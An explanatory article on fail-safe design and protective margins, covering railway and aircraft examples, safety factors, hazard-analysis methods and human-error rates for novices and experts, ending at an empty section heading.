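# Fail-safe design for users of varying skill

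## What fail-safe design is

Fail-safe design means arranging a machine, procedure or computer program so that a broken part or a wrong action causes little or no harm. Designers who work this way assume that even good parts will break and careful people will make mistakes. Railways, lifts, boilers, aircraft, power tools and word processors all contain examples, and most users never notice them.

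The dead man's handle on a train is the plainest example of fail-safe design. The train runs only while the driver holds the handle, and if the driver lets go, the brakes come on. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) groups it with the safety valve of a steam boiler, which releases steam when the pressure gets too high, as classical devices by which a system shuts itself down. The news organisation ProPublica reports that a New York subway worker had a heart attack on a G train, his hands lost their grip on the controls, and the train slowed to a stop.

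The handle's only job is to stop the train if the driver becomes incapacitated. Stopping is a nuisance to everyone aboard, but it puts hardly anyone in danger. The handle did nothing for the man's heart, and it would not protect passengers if a driver who was awake and holding on firmly took a bend too fast.

Other devices work the same way. Leveson (2006), in *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, a lecture for engineering students at MIT, describes air brakes. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so if a line bursts, the pressure falls and the brakes engage. A railway semaphore whose cable breaks goes to STOP. A bathyscaphe, a deep-diving vessel, carries ballast held by magnets; if the power fails, the ballast drops and the vessel rises. Each of these machines needs a continuous force to keep operating and goes to a safe state when that force stops, without anything having to detect the failure.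 Leveson calls such safeguards passive and generally prefers them to active ones, which depend on something detecting and correcting the problem. However, passive safeguards leave the designer less freedom and are not always feasible.

### Errors, failures, hazards and harm

An error is a wrong action by a person, or a wrong output or action by a system, whether or not it causes harm. A failure occurs when a component or system stops doing its job, as when a cable snaps or a valve sticks. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a spinning blade or a tank of poisonous gas, and harm is the injury, damage or loss itself. A cook who leaves the gas on and comes back a minute later has made an error and created a hazard but harmed nobody.

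*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a fault as the cause of a problem, an error as the wrong internal state that the fault produces, and a failure as what occurs when that state reaches the user. A typist's wrong key is therefore an error in ordinary speech but a fault in this taxonomy. These distinctions help explain why a fault may do no damage. For example, a program may overwrite a wrong value in memory before using it, so no failure occurs.

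The two main forms of human error are slips, in which a person carries out a sound plan wrongly, and mistakes, in which the person follows the plan correctly but the plan is wrong. The distinction owes much to the psychologist James Reason. In *Error Messages*, a review of one of Reason's books, Darby (2014) retells the incident that got him interested in the subject. In the early 1970s, Reason was making tea when his cat began howling for food, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. This was a slip. Both routines were habitual, his mind was on something else, and he did a step from one while doing the other. An example of a mistake is when a nurse correctly measures out a medicine that the doctor should never have chosen.

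James Reason defines error in relation to the goal of an action and excludes the effects of luck, good or bad. A pedestrian hit by falling space debris has not made an error, and a golfer whose sliced ball bounces off a tree onto the green has not played well.

The important difference for a designer is that slips are easier to detect than mistakes. A slip clashes with what the person meant to do, so people usually notice it soon, as with cat food in a teapot. A mistake can go unnoticed for a long time, and even after it is found, people may disagree about whether it was a mistake. Reason (1995) therefore argues in *Understanding adverse events* that different types of error require different methods of risk management. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, makes users type a project's full name before they can delete it. ProPublica describes such checks as a way to break autopilot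 behaviour, which means they are aimed at slips. A user who wrongly believes that nobody needs the project any more will type the name and delete it, and only a backup can help after that.

### The expected harm of one use

A short formula shows the places where a designer can intervene:

**expected harm of one use = chance of an error × chance that nothing stops it × loss that follows**

In an invented example, one use of a program in a hundred deletes the wrong file, one in ten of those deletions goes unnoticed until too late, and rebuilding the file takes 20 hours. The expected harm is 0.01 × 0.1 × 20 hours, or 72 seconds of work per use. Better labels that halve the error rate reduce it to 36 seconds. A backup that cuts the rebuilding time to six minutes reduces it from 72 seconds to about a third of a second, even though people delete the wrong file just as often. If several errors are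 possible, the designer calculates the expected harm of each and adds them up. If the harm starts with a part failing, the designer uses the chance of that failure instead of the chance of an error.

Leveson gives engineers a standard order of preference: eliminate the hazard if possible, then make it less likely to arise, then control it if it arises, then limit the damage. These measures act on different factors in the formula.

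| Approach | Factor it lowers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | The loss, because the hazard is gone | Fireproof material in place of flammable material |
| Error-proof design (poka-yoke) | The chance of an error | A coffee grinder that runs only with its lid closed |
| Stopping the error in time | The chance that nothing stops it | The dead man's handle |
| Damage reduction | The loss, once an accident is under way | A car's steering column that collapses in a crash |

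People use "foolproof" and "fail-safe" for much the same objects as "poka-yoke", a Japanese term meaning "avoiding mistakes". But a grinder whose motor starts only when the lid is closed is error-proof, because the user cannot set the blade spinning with a finger in the way. Fail-safe design applies once an error or failure has happened.

In Hansson's account, inherent safety means excluding the hazard, whereas other methods enclose it or cope with it. He rates a chemical reaction at low temperature and pressure above the same reaction at high pressure in a vessel built to withstand it. Even a strong vessel can burst under high pressure, and running the reaction at low pressure removes that hazard.

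A device that stops errors may itself be out of order when it is needed. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on occupational safety, describes a protection system in which a sensor detects, for example, that a machine is running too fast, and electronics cut the power to the motor. The system also checks itself and has a secondary switch-off in case its own parts fail. The entry still rates it "not completely fail-safe", because there is only a certain probability that it will be available when needed. Such a design can make the chance that nothing stops an error very small, but not zero.

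The formula is more useful for sorting measures than for calculating. Hansson points out that probabilities are known only in cases like dice and roulette wheels. Engineers may have decent failure rates for familiar components, but nobody can meaningfully quantify how people will behave with a new, untested design. Multiplication also hides how severe each injury is, which matters to the person at the machine. A thousand nicked fingers and one lost hand could have the same expected harm on some scale of loss, but most people would choose the nicks.

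### The fire door and the vault door

ProPublica notes that the law requires the locks on a building's fire doors to release when fire breaks out and the power fails, so that people inside can escape. A bank vault should stay locked when the power fails, because its door protects the contents from people outside. Defining fail-safe as "leading to a state with little harm" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies whom or what the door protects.

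Engineers call the vault's behaviour fail-secure. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *fail safe* as a way of shutting down that prevents damage to data, property and life, though security may still suffer. It defines *fail secure* as a way of shutting down that keeps the system secure, though damage may still occur. On these definitions, neither behaviour is more cautious, since each allows a loss that the other prevents.

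A clerk locked in a vault during a fire would need the door to open, as a fire door does. The designer then has to put the clerk's safety above the cash's, or build a release that works only from the inside. Choosing which matters more is a value judgement that engineering can't determine.

The safe state can also change with circumstances, even when the thing protected stays the same. Leveson observes that a process may have several safe states and that shutting down is sometimes not enough. For example, an errant rocket may have to be blown up. The device that destroys it is also a hazard. Leveson cites the emergency destruct facility on a French weather balloon, which can do harm if it is set off inadvertently.

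### When there is no stopped state

Leveson points out that a protection system can move a machine to a safe state only if such a state exists and there is enough time between detecting the hazard and the loss. A train can stop almost anywhere, so a dead man's handle can make it safe by stopping it. A nuclear plant can shut down, and a spacecraft cruising between planets can go into a sleep state. Even the early Apollo missions had something similar, because they flew a path on which the spacecraft would coast back to Earth if its engines failed on arrival at the Moon. An airliner over the ocean cannot stop in flight, and its nearest safe state is a runway some hours away.

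In aviation, "fail-safe" therefore means that the aircraft keeps flying. Under *AC 25.1309-1A*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 1988 guidance, designers were to assume that any single element, component or connection could fail during any one flight, "regardless of its probability", and such a failure should not prevent continued safe flight and landing. In the formula, the designer sets the chance of the failure to one and must still make the outcome tolerable. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) replaced that guidance but retains a section on the fail-safe design concept and still refers to a "no-single-failure requirement".

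Designers meet this demand partly through fault tolerance, which Avižienis and colleagues define as avoiding failures of service in the presence of faults. In a car with two brake circuits, for example, the driver can still brake if one circuit leaks. The dead man's handle is not fault-tolerant in this sense, because no second driver takes over and the train stops before completing its journey.

Fail-operational is a stricter and narrower standard. DINACIA, Uruguay's civil aviation authority, applies the term to a system that can complete a specified phase of flight, such as a landing, if any single component fails after the aircraft has passed a certain point. The backup can be a different kind of system. In one arrangement DINACIA describes, if the automatic landing system fails, the pilot completes the landing by hand with guidance from a head-up display.

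Aircraft designers also let some parts fail to protect more important ones. If a jet engine loses several fan blades, the imbalance could shake the wing apart, so engineers design the engine's mounting to break before the main wing structure does. The engine falls off and the aircraft flies on without it. Duplicate systems, reserve strength and successive barriers belong to the broader subject of protective margins.

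### From grave losses to small ones

Fail-safe design ideally removes the consequences of error, but in practice it only reduces them. Reason makes a similar point about error itself, arguing that human fallibility can be moderated but never eliminated. SawStop, a safety system for table saws, senses the electrical conductivity of flesh and stops the blade in under a thousandth of a second, so a user who would have lost a thumb gets, at worst, a small nick. The FAA's rules for aircraft brakes allow a single brake failure to increase the braked stopping distance, but to no more than double.

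Other designs make a loss recoverable without making it smaller. If a user accidentally closes a browser window, all its tabs close too, but the browser can restore them. Automatic saving lets a user recover an evening's writing after a power failure, except for the last minute or two.

Avižienis and colleagues define a fail-safe system as one whose failures are all minor "to an acceptable extent", and they add that no system is ever totally safe. Somebody has to decide what extent is acceptable, and that decision will depend on who is likely to use the system.

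Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to answer almost any question, can write a false answer as fluently as a true one. AI agents also use tools to take actions, such as running commands or changing files, so an agent's error may be an unwanted action. Both kinds of error can happen even when no part of the system has broken.

The saw, the browser and the agent each have to serve people who differ greatly in how often they make errors and how well they recover. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a beginner makes an error once in 20 uses and catches half of them in time, while an expert makes one once in 200 uses and catches nine in ten. If the same loss is at stake, the beginner's expected harm per use is fifty times the expert's. Making the loss smaller reduces expected harm by the same proportion for both. A warning that only the expert understands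 helps the person who needs it less. A lock that keeps beginners away from a dangerous function may also block an expert who needs that function. The designer seldom knows in advance which of them will be using the system.

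## How protective margins are built and sized

A protective margin is the room a design leaves between an error and serious harm. It can be spare strength, distance, time or a way to recover. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) lists 24 principles engineers use to make systems safer and sorts them into four families: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards.

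*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) illustrates inherently safe design with an airship that contains no hydrogen and so cannot have a hydrogen fire. A safety reserve is strength or distance beyond what the designer expects to need. Safe fail covers fail-safe devices such as the dead man's handle and the electrical fuse. Procedural safeguards are measures outside the machine itself, such as training, audits and posted warnings.

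One machine can combine several kinds of protection. A factory that heats a liquid with steam in a closed steel vessel could run the process at a lower temperature, buy a vessel with a thicker wall, fit a steam valve that springs shut when the power fails, and train the operators to watch the pressure. Of these protections, the training depends most on who is on shift.

### Holding less of what can do harm

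The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz gave inherent safety its best-known rule in a 1977 lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", according to the chemical engineering magazine CEP (2012). Kletz argues in *Inherently Safer Plants* that a plant should hold so little of a dangerous material that losing all of it would hardly matter.

Two disasters made the rule famous. In 1974 a plant at Flixborough in England leaked cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, and the vapour exploded. Only a small part of the liquid reacted on each pass, so the plant repeatedly recycled the rest and held a large stock of it, hot and under pressure. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Murphy and Ackroyd blame the leak mainly on a badly engineered bypass, but they add that a smaller stock would have made the consequences much less severe. Ten years later, a plant at Bhopal in India leaked methyl isocyanate, a toxic intermediate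 made on the way to the final product. Kletz observes that storing it was convenient but not essential. Many companies cut their stocks drastically afterwards.

A plant can also hold less hazardous material at a time by processing it faster. Leveson writes that manufacturers used to make nitroglycerine in one large batch that stayed in the reactor for two hours. They now use a small continuous-flow reactor, where the material spends two minutes.

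Another method is to substitute a safer material. Waterworks can control the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid. If an operator adds too much carbon dioxide, the excess does not dissolve, so the water cannot be overdosed. The error is harmless whether a beginner or an expert makes it, even if they don't notice it.

Kletz points out that even a passive safeguard is not inherently safe. Fire insulation works without anyone switching it on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Using a material that does not burn avoids both problems.

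Removing one hazard can introduce another. Murphy and Ackroyd note that a solvent with a lower boiling point can help prevent a runaway reaction, but it also gives off more flammable vapour. Cost and habit also discourage companies from adopting safer designs. Kletz discusses Higee, a compact rotating machine that can halve the capital cost of distillation equipment while holding less liquid. Few companies had bought one, because distillation equipment makes up a small share of a project's cost and managers did not want to risk delays from a new technology for a small saving.

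Some hazards can't be removed because they are part of what the product does. A saw needs a sharp blade, and a bridge has to carry traffic. In such cases, designers often rely on protective margins.

### Load and strength

A safety factor is the load a structure can bear divided by the load expected in use. Hansson traces the term to an 1858 engineering manual and reports that in the 1860s a German railway engineer recommended a factor of 2 for tension. In the engineer's narrower sense, a safety margin is a difference rather than a ratio, such as the minimum distance between two aircraft in flight.

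A safety factor of 2 can provide very different amounts of protection. Suppose a manufacturer's bolts snap at an average twist of 100 units and mechanics tighten them with an average twist of 50, so the safety factor is 2. Suppose also that the snapping point and the applied twist are independent and follow normal, bell-shaped distributions, each with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10.

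A bolt snaps if the load exceeds its strength. The calculation therefore uses the difference between the two:

**distance from failure = (mean strength − mean load) ÷ √(strength deviation² + load deviation²)**

In this example, the average margin is 50 ÷ √(10² + 10²), or about 3.5 standard deviations. A normally distributed margin falls at least that far below its mean with a probability of about 0.0002, so about one bolt in 5,000 snaps.

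Now the manufacturer starts selling the bolts to beginners as well. Some beginners barely tighten them and others overtighten them. The average load stays at 50, but its standard deviation rises to 20. The distance from failure drops to 50 ÷ √(10² + 20²), or about 2.2, and the probability of snapping rises to about 0.013, or one bolt in 80. The safety factor is still 2, but bolts snap about 60 times as often because the load varies more between users.

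Structural engineers call this distance the reliability index. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, reports that the Eurocode, the European design standard, normally sets a target of 3.8 for a working life of 50 years, a probability of failure somewhat below one in 10,000. The target is 4.3 where failure would have grave consequences and 3.3 where it would matter less. If the bolt maker aimed for 3.8 for each bolt, the mean strength would have to be 104 for the mechanics alone, a safety factor of about 2.1, and 135 for the mixed group, a safety factor of about 2.7.

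In routine design, engineers seldom do the full probabilistic calculation. They multiply the loads by one set of factors and divide the strengths by another, and code writers have partly calibrated these factors to reliability targets. Elishakoff (2004), in *Safety Factors and Reliability*, argues that safety factors are much easier to understand in probabilistic terms. Lacasse (2022), of the Norwegian Geotechnical Institute, objects to rules that require the same factor for cases with different uncertainties. A factor of 1.5 gives an impression of certainty, though a slope with that factor may be very safe or not safe at all, depending on how well engineers know the soil.

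The probabilistic calculation has its own weakness, because it depends on the shape of the curve far from the average. Hansson notes that test data are often too sparse to show which type of distribution applies, and that the choice makes little difference in the middle but can make a very large one at the extremes. Suppose the mixed group's load follows a lognormal curve, which has a longer tail on the high side, with the same mean of 50 and standard deviation of 20. The chance of a load above 70 is then 14%, compared with 16% on the normal curve, a difference that a manufacturer would need many measurements to detect. But the chance of a load above 150 is about one in 900, compared with three in ten million on the normal curve.

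According to Hansson, standard accounts say that the spare strength provided by safety factors is meant to cover five things: higher loads than foreseen, worse materials than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error, for example in the design. Only the loads and materials are well suited to statistical analysis.

An explosion that killed four people at T2 Laboratories in Florida in 2007 shows that a large pressure margin can provide almost no time if an unforeseen reaction occurs. Murphy and Ackroyd report that the reactor normally ran at 50 psi (pounds per square inch) and was rated for 600 psi, twelve times as much. The intended reaction got out of control and set off a second reaction that released far more heat. The vessel had a disc designed to burst at 400 psi and release the pressure, but by then nothing could stop the reaction.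 Later tests measured pressure rises of around 2,200 bar (32,000 psi) a minute. At that rate, the pressure would rise from 400 to 600 psi in less than half a second.

A margin can also shrink after the design is finished. Lacasse describes a slope at Alta in northern Norway where people placed fill and built a new house in 2015. The fill made a landslide more likely, and the house exposed more people to one. During the 2020 snowmelt, water pressure in the ground rose higher than it had been since the changes, and the slope slid, carrying eight buildings into the sea.

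A safety factor also does little about gross errors. A factor of 2, for example, will not save a beam if the designer misplaced a decimal point. Thorburn and MacArthur consider gross errors in design or construction the greatest risk to public safety, and they worry that too much emphasis on adjusting safety factors disguises this risk.

### One vessel, four analyses

Engineers use several methods of analysis to find where a margin is needed, and each is suited to finding different problems. The heated vessel can illustrate all of them. A temperature sensor sends readings to a controller, which opens and closes the steam valve. If the pressure gets too high, an alarm sounds and an operator shuts off the steam by hand. If the pressure rises further, an automatic trip with its own sensor closes a second valve. A real vessel would also have a relief valve, which this example omits to simplify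 the arithmetic.

**Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)** works upwards from the parts. The analyst lists every part, asks how it could fail, and writes down what each failure would cause.

| Part | How it fails | What follows | Who notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature sensor | Reads too low | The controller leaves the steam on and the pressure rises | The operator, if the alarm works |
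| Steam valve | Sticks open | The pressure rises although the controller has signalled the valve to close | The operator, if the alarm works |
| Alarm | Stays silent | Nothing, until the pressure rises | Nobody, unless someone tests it |
| Trip valve | Sticks open | Nothing, until the pressure rises | Nobody, unless someone tests it |

The last two rows are the most useful. A broken alarm causes no trouble on an ordinary day, so it can stay broken for months, and the table makes it obvious that somebody has to test it. But the analyst considers one failure at a time, so no row covers a stuck steam valve and a broken alarm together. Either alone is a nuisance, but together they leave only the trip to prevent the vessel from exploding.

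**A fault tree** works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with the accident and asks what would have to be true for it to happen:

**vessel bursts = heating runs on AND operator does not stop it AND trip fails**

**heating runs on = sensor reads too low OR steam valve sticks open**

The tree shows combinations of faults, and any single fault that appears on several branches. Suppose the designer saves money by connecting the trip to the controller's temperature sensor. One falsely low reading would then keep the steam on and also prevent the trip from acting. An analyst who draws the tree carefully will find the same sensor in two places. But the tree contains only the causes that somebody thought of. An analyst at T2 who did not know about the second reaction would have drawn no branch for it.

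FMEA and fault trees are used mainly to find things that break. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *An application of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to risk assessment* (2013) criticizes established methods in general for concentrating on components that fail or malfunction, alone or in combination. Accidents can also happen when every component works as designed.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) addresses this gap. The analyst treats the vessel as a set of human and automatic controllers and examines each command they can give. A command can do harm if it is missing when needed, given under the wrong conditions, given too early or too late, or stopped too soon or too late.

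A "steam on" command can become unsafe after a brief power failure, even when the controller, valve and sensor all work as designed. When the power returns, the controller may resume heating from where it left off while the pump that circulates the liquid stays off, so part of the liquid overheats. Leveson's advice on protective devices is to make sure the system is in a safe state before it resumes. The analysis also treats the operator as a controller, whose picture of the vessel may be wrong. For example, a maintenance crew might switch off the trip for a test and forget to switch it back on, and the operator would go on relying on it.

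STPA does not produce probabilities, so an analyst may find dozens of ways control could go wrong but have no indication of which to deal with first. The result also depends on whether the analyst has drawn the controllers and their commands correctly.

**Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA)** does give a number. The analyst picks one accident sequence, estimates how often it starts, and multiplies that rate by the probability that each barrier fails when needed. This splits one factor of the expected-harm formula, the chance that nothing stops the error, into a separate number for each barrier. Suppose the heating runs on once in ten years, the operator fails to respond one time in ten, and the trip fails one time in a hundred:

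**0.1 a year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year**

The vessel would burst once in 10,000 years on average. Now remove the credit for the operator:

**0.1 a year × 0.01 = 0.001 a year**

Without the operator, the expected frequency is once in 1,000 years. If the company's limit is once in 10,000 years, that is ten times too high, so the design meets the limit only with the operator. To meet it without relying on the operator, the company would need another barrier that fails no more than one time in ten.

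A lot therefore depends on whether the operator should be credited as a safeguard. By convention, analysts assume a 0.1 probability of failure for a trained operator who gets a clear alarm and has enough time to act, and give no credit otherwise. The figure is a round number for planning that nobody has measured on the people at this vessel, and a newcomer on the night shift may well do worse than an experienced colleague. At T2, the pressure could have risen from the disc's setting to the vessel's rating before anyone could respond, so an operator would have earned no credit at that stage.

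The trip's 0.01 chance of being out of order depends on how often it fails and how often staff test it. Suppose it fails silently once in 50 years on average, and staff test it once a year. Each failure goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the trip is out of order for half a year in every 50, or 1% of the time. If staff test it only every four years, it is out of order about 4% of the time, and the vessel bursts about four times as often. Leveson mentions equipment that tests a sensor automatically by simulating the danger, with a further monitor to check that the tests continue. She also warns that the complexity added by each such device makes the protection less likely to work when needed.

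Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is good for deciding whether one known accident sequence has enough barriers. It leaves out sequences that nobody has listed, and multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities is valid only if the barriers fail independently.

### Barriers that fail together

In the earlier example, the designer connects the trip to the controller's temperature sensor. If low sensor readings account for 0.06 of the 0.1 times a year that heating runs on, the trip does nothing in those cases, and only the operator, who fails with probability 0.1, can prevent a burst. The vessel then bursts 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.006 times a year by this route alone, or about once in 170 years instead of once in 10,000. A careless analyst would still list the trip's failure probability as 0.01 in the LOPA, because the trip itself is no less reliable than before.

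Leveson calls it a common-cause failure when several components fail for the same reason. A second copy of a part protects against wear in the first, but a flood or a design error can disable both. Extra copies also add weight, maintenance and complexity, and they can make people overconfident. Leveson gives the space shuttle Challenger as an example of this overconfidence.

Independence is especially hard to achieve in a device that monitors another. Leveson observes that the monitor usually needs access to the information it checks, and that this access can corrupt the information. The monitor's designers may also share the wrong assumptions of the machine's designers. Software engineers have tried writing several versions of a program and letting them vote on the result, but the versions had many faults in common. Copies of one AI model can also share errors.

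Barriers that work by different physical means are less likely to fail together. Hansson describes the Swedish plan for storing nuclear waste, which seals the waste in a copper canister, surrounds the canister with clay, and buries both deep in rock chosen to slow any leak towards the surface. If the copper corrodes for a reason nobody thought of, the clay may still hold the waste.

The Titanic's hull had 16 watertight compartments, and four of them could flood without danger. People therefore believed the ship was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. About 1,500 people died when it sank in 1912. Hansson's lesson is that improving an early barrier, such as the hull, does not justify weakening a later one, such as the lifeboats. Lifeboats are useful whatever causes a ship to sink, including causes that the hull's designer misjudged.

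### Lifeboats for an unsinkable ship

Hansson turns this lesson into an argument about how far engineers should trust their calculations. It relies on a distinction from decision theory. Under *risk*, people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Under *uncertainty*, they do not know the probabilities well enough, or do not even know all the possible outcomes. His argument runs roughly as follows:

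1. An estimate of the probability of an accident rests on theory, data and arithmetic, and any of these may be wrong.
2. The calculation cannot accurately correct for this possibility, because the correction would be part of the same calculation and might be wrong too.
3. Some dangers have no meaningful probability in the first place, such as a new type of failure that nobody has foreseen.
4. If the estimate is wrong, or if such a danger arises, the result may be disastrous, and a further barrier could still save lives.
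5. Engineers should therefore sometimes keep a barrier even if the estimate shows that it is not worth its cost.

Hansson imagines a shipbuilder who has a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to a risk analysis, the chance of sinking is extremely low. According to a cost-benefit analysis, lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save, and the same money would save far more lives elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should still include the lifeboats, because the calculations may be wrong.

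Those who favour probabilistic design can dispute the second premise. Varshney and Alemzadeh distinguish risk from uncertainty, but they note that some decision theorists think probabilities can express all uncertainty. Vrouwenvelder describes how structural engineers apply this view. They treat a probability as a degree of belief, so they can include doubts about a model in the calculation along with the scatter in the strength of steel, and update the result when new evidence arrives.

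This reply partly succeeds in the lifeboat case. Suppose the calculated chance of sinking is one in ten million, but the engineer thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the calculation is badly wrong and the true chance is one in 1,000. This doubt adds one in a million to the chance of sinking, making it 11 times the calculated figure. The cost per life saved falls from 1,000 million dollars to about 90 million. If the engineer puts the chance of such an error at one in 100, the cost falls to about 10 million.

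An engineer can include in a calculation the chance that the calculation itself is wrong, but the answer then depends almost entirely on the chance the engineer assumes. Nobody has good data on how often analyses of unsinkable ships are badly wrong. Hansson's second premise holds if it means that no one can make this correction accurately. That is closer to what he writes than the claim that no correction is possible, which would be too strong.

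The other reply is about cost, because Hansson gives no rule for when to stop adding barriers. The possibility that a calculation is wrong would also justify a second set of lifeboats, and a third. Under Vrouwenvelder's basic rule, the designer stops where the cost of building plus the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of failure is lowest. The cost of failure includes an amount for any lives at stake, and ethical or legal limits on the danger to people may also apply.

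Suppose a structure has the same load and strength figures as the bolt for mixed users, and its failure would cost 10 million euros. Raising the mean strength from 100 to 135 lowers the expected loss from about 127,000 euros to about 700, so it is worth doing if it costs less than 126,000. Raising the strength further to 155 could save at most another 700 euros. Past a certain point, the money spent on more strength could prevent more harm elsewhere.

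Safety margins may already be larger than intended. TUM's *Structural design code of the 21th century*, a research project in Munich, looks for "hidden safety" in building codes, which use simplified models often chosen to err on the side of strength. A margin can also create new dangers, which *Is it safe?*, a thesis on safety factors, calls countervailing risks. A thicker wall makes a vessel stronger, but also harder to lift and support.

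In practice the two camps are closer than the lifeboat case suggests. Vrouwenvelder recommends robustness against hazards that designers have overlooked, so that a building can lose a column for any reason without collapsing completely. This closely resembles Hansson's further barrier. Hansson also calls probabilistic analysis an important tool, and Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that the two approaches complement each other. Probabilities are particularly useful for setting priorities and judging how much a measure achieves, while safety factors are needed for dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate.

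A designer can use the calculation to compare measures and find the weakest barrier, but should be reluctant to use it to justify removing the last barrier before a disaster, especially if that barrier is cheap. The case for keeping the barrier is weaker if it is expensive or creates a serious hazard itself.

Human error is the hardest thing to include in a protective margin. Vrouwenvelder lists design errors, construction errors, misuse and poor maintenance among the foreseeable hazards to a structure. But he acknowledges that structural reliability analysis is still far from being combined with methods for estimating human error, and that engineers mostly leave such errors to quality assurance.

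## How skill changes the errors a design must survive

Quality assurance can catch errors by a company's own designers and builders, but it does much less about errors by the product's users, some of whom know the task well while others are trying it for the first time.

Skill, for a designer's purposes, is a person's ability to do a particular task correctly in the conditions where it arises, and to notice and repair errors in time. An experienced surgeon using a table saw for the first time is a novice at that task. Confidence is a person's estimate of their skill, and even professionals can get it badly wrong. Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008), in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, describe a test in which 30 experienced analysts estimated how often people make various errors. The analysts' beliefs about their accuracy overlapped only 23% with their actual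 accuracy, and they were over-confident as often as under-confident.

Years in a job are a poor measure too. Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, draw on a meta-analysis of work experience and job performance. Performance had a correlation of 0.43 with the amount of experience, such as how often someone had done something, and 0.41 with experience of the specific task. Its correlation with time-based measures was weaker. Even a correlation of 0.43 means that experience accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in performance, so two people with equal practice can still perform very differently.

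### Habits, rules and reasoning

In 1983 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished three levels at which people control their actions. At the *skill-based* level they act from habit with little conscious attention, as an experienced driver does when changing gear. At the *rule-based* level they recognise a situation and apply a learned rule, such as "if the pressure alarm sounds, shut the steam valve". At the *knowledge-based* level no rule seems to fit, so they have to reason from what they understand of the machine.

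The names are a little misleading. People fall back on knowledge-based behaviour when they don't already know what to do, and experts use all three levels, not just the skill-based one.

James Reason later matched types of error to these levels. Slips, such as putting cat food in the teapot, happen at the level of habit. Mistakes come either from applying the wrong rule or from faulty reasoning.

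A new operator at the heated vessel has few habits or rules to rely on, so she has to reason about much of what she sees. She may conclude that the vessel is cooling because the temperature reading is falling, when the sensor has failed. A colleague with 20 years' experience is more likely to reach for a valve where it was on the old control panel, or to ignore an alarm because the last five were false. Experts usually make fewer errors, but they make some that a novice can't. The new operator won't reach for the valve's old position out of habit, because she never learned the old panel.

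The same protection can fail with novices and experts for different reasons. Suppose the controls display "Open valve 3?" and require a yes before acting. The novice reads the question carefully but doesn't know the right answer. The expert knows the answer but has pressed "yes" so often that he does it before reading. A valve that opens slowly and can be closed again would help both, because the expert has time to notice his slip and the novice has time to see the effect of her choice.

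### Error rates for a novice and an expert

SPAR-H is a human reliability analysis method for estimating the probability of human error, which researchers at Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst starts with a standard error rate and multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes errors more or less likely. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) gives the standard rates as 0.01 for diagnosis (working out what is going on) and 0.001 for action (carrying out steps). Low experience multiplies the diagnosis rate by 10 and the action rate by 3, while high experience halves both rates.

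HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, dates from 1985 and applies to any industry. As Bell and Williams (2016) explain in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, the analyst picks one of nine general types of task, each with its own error rate, and then adjusts for up to 38 conditions. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what share of it applies:

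**multiplier used = (maximum multiplier − 1) × share + 1**

HEART multiplies the standard error rate by up to 3 for an inexperienced operator. If the analyst thinks 40% of this effect applies, the multiplier is (3 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 1.8. HEART doesn't lower the rate for experts, so an expert in good conditions gets the standard rate.

Suppose an operator has to return the heated vessel to normal running after maintenance, following a written procedure with some checks. HEART's error rate for this type of task is 0.003. In SPAR-H, following the steps is an action, while working out why something looks wrong during the restart is a diagnosis.

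Suppose also that a separate barrier stops nine in ten of the expert's errors from causing harm. For a novice to have the same residual risk as the expert, the two products have to match:

**novice's error rate × chance the novice's barrier fails = expert's error rate × chance the expert's barrier fails**

| Task and method | Novice | Expert | Ratio | Barrier the novice needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
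| Following the steps, HEART | 0.003 × 3 = 0.009 | 0.003 | 3 | Fails 1 time in 30 |
| Following the steps, SPAR-H | 0.001 × 3 = 0.003 | 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 | 6 | Fails 1 time in 60 |
| Working out what is wrong, SPAR-H | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 20 | Fails 1 time in 200 |

The barrier has to improve in proportion to the users' error rate. The automatic trip described earlier was out of order 1% of the time if staff tested it once a year. To halve that to 0.5%, they would have to test it every six months.

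This assumes that the barrier works equally well whoever is on shift. If the barrier is operators noticing their own errors, the novice has a worse barrier as well as a higher error rate. Suppose a novice catches half her errors and an expert nine in ten, as in the invented example at the start. The novice is then 100 times as likely to leave a wrong diagnosis uncorrected, not 20 times. For the overall risk to be the same, an automatic barrier that is allowed to fail one time in ten behind the expert could fail only one time in 1,000 behind the novice.

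A plant with mostly experienced staff still has to plan for novices. If novices make one diagnosis in ten, the average SPAR-H error rate is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0145, and novices account for about two-thirds of the errors.

### How far to trust the multipliers

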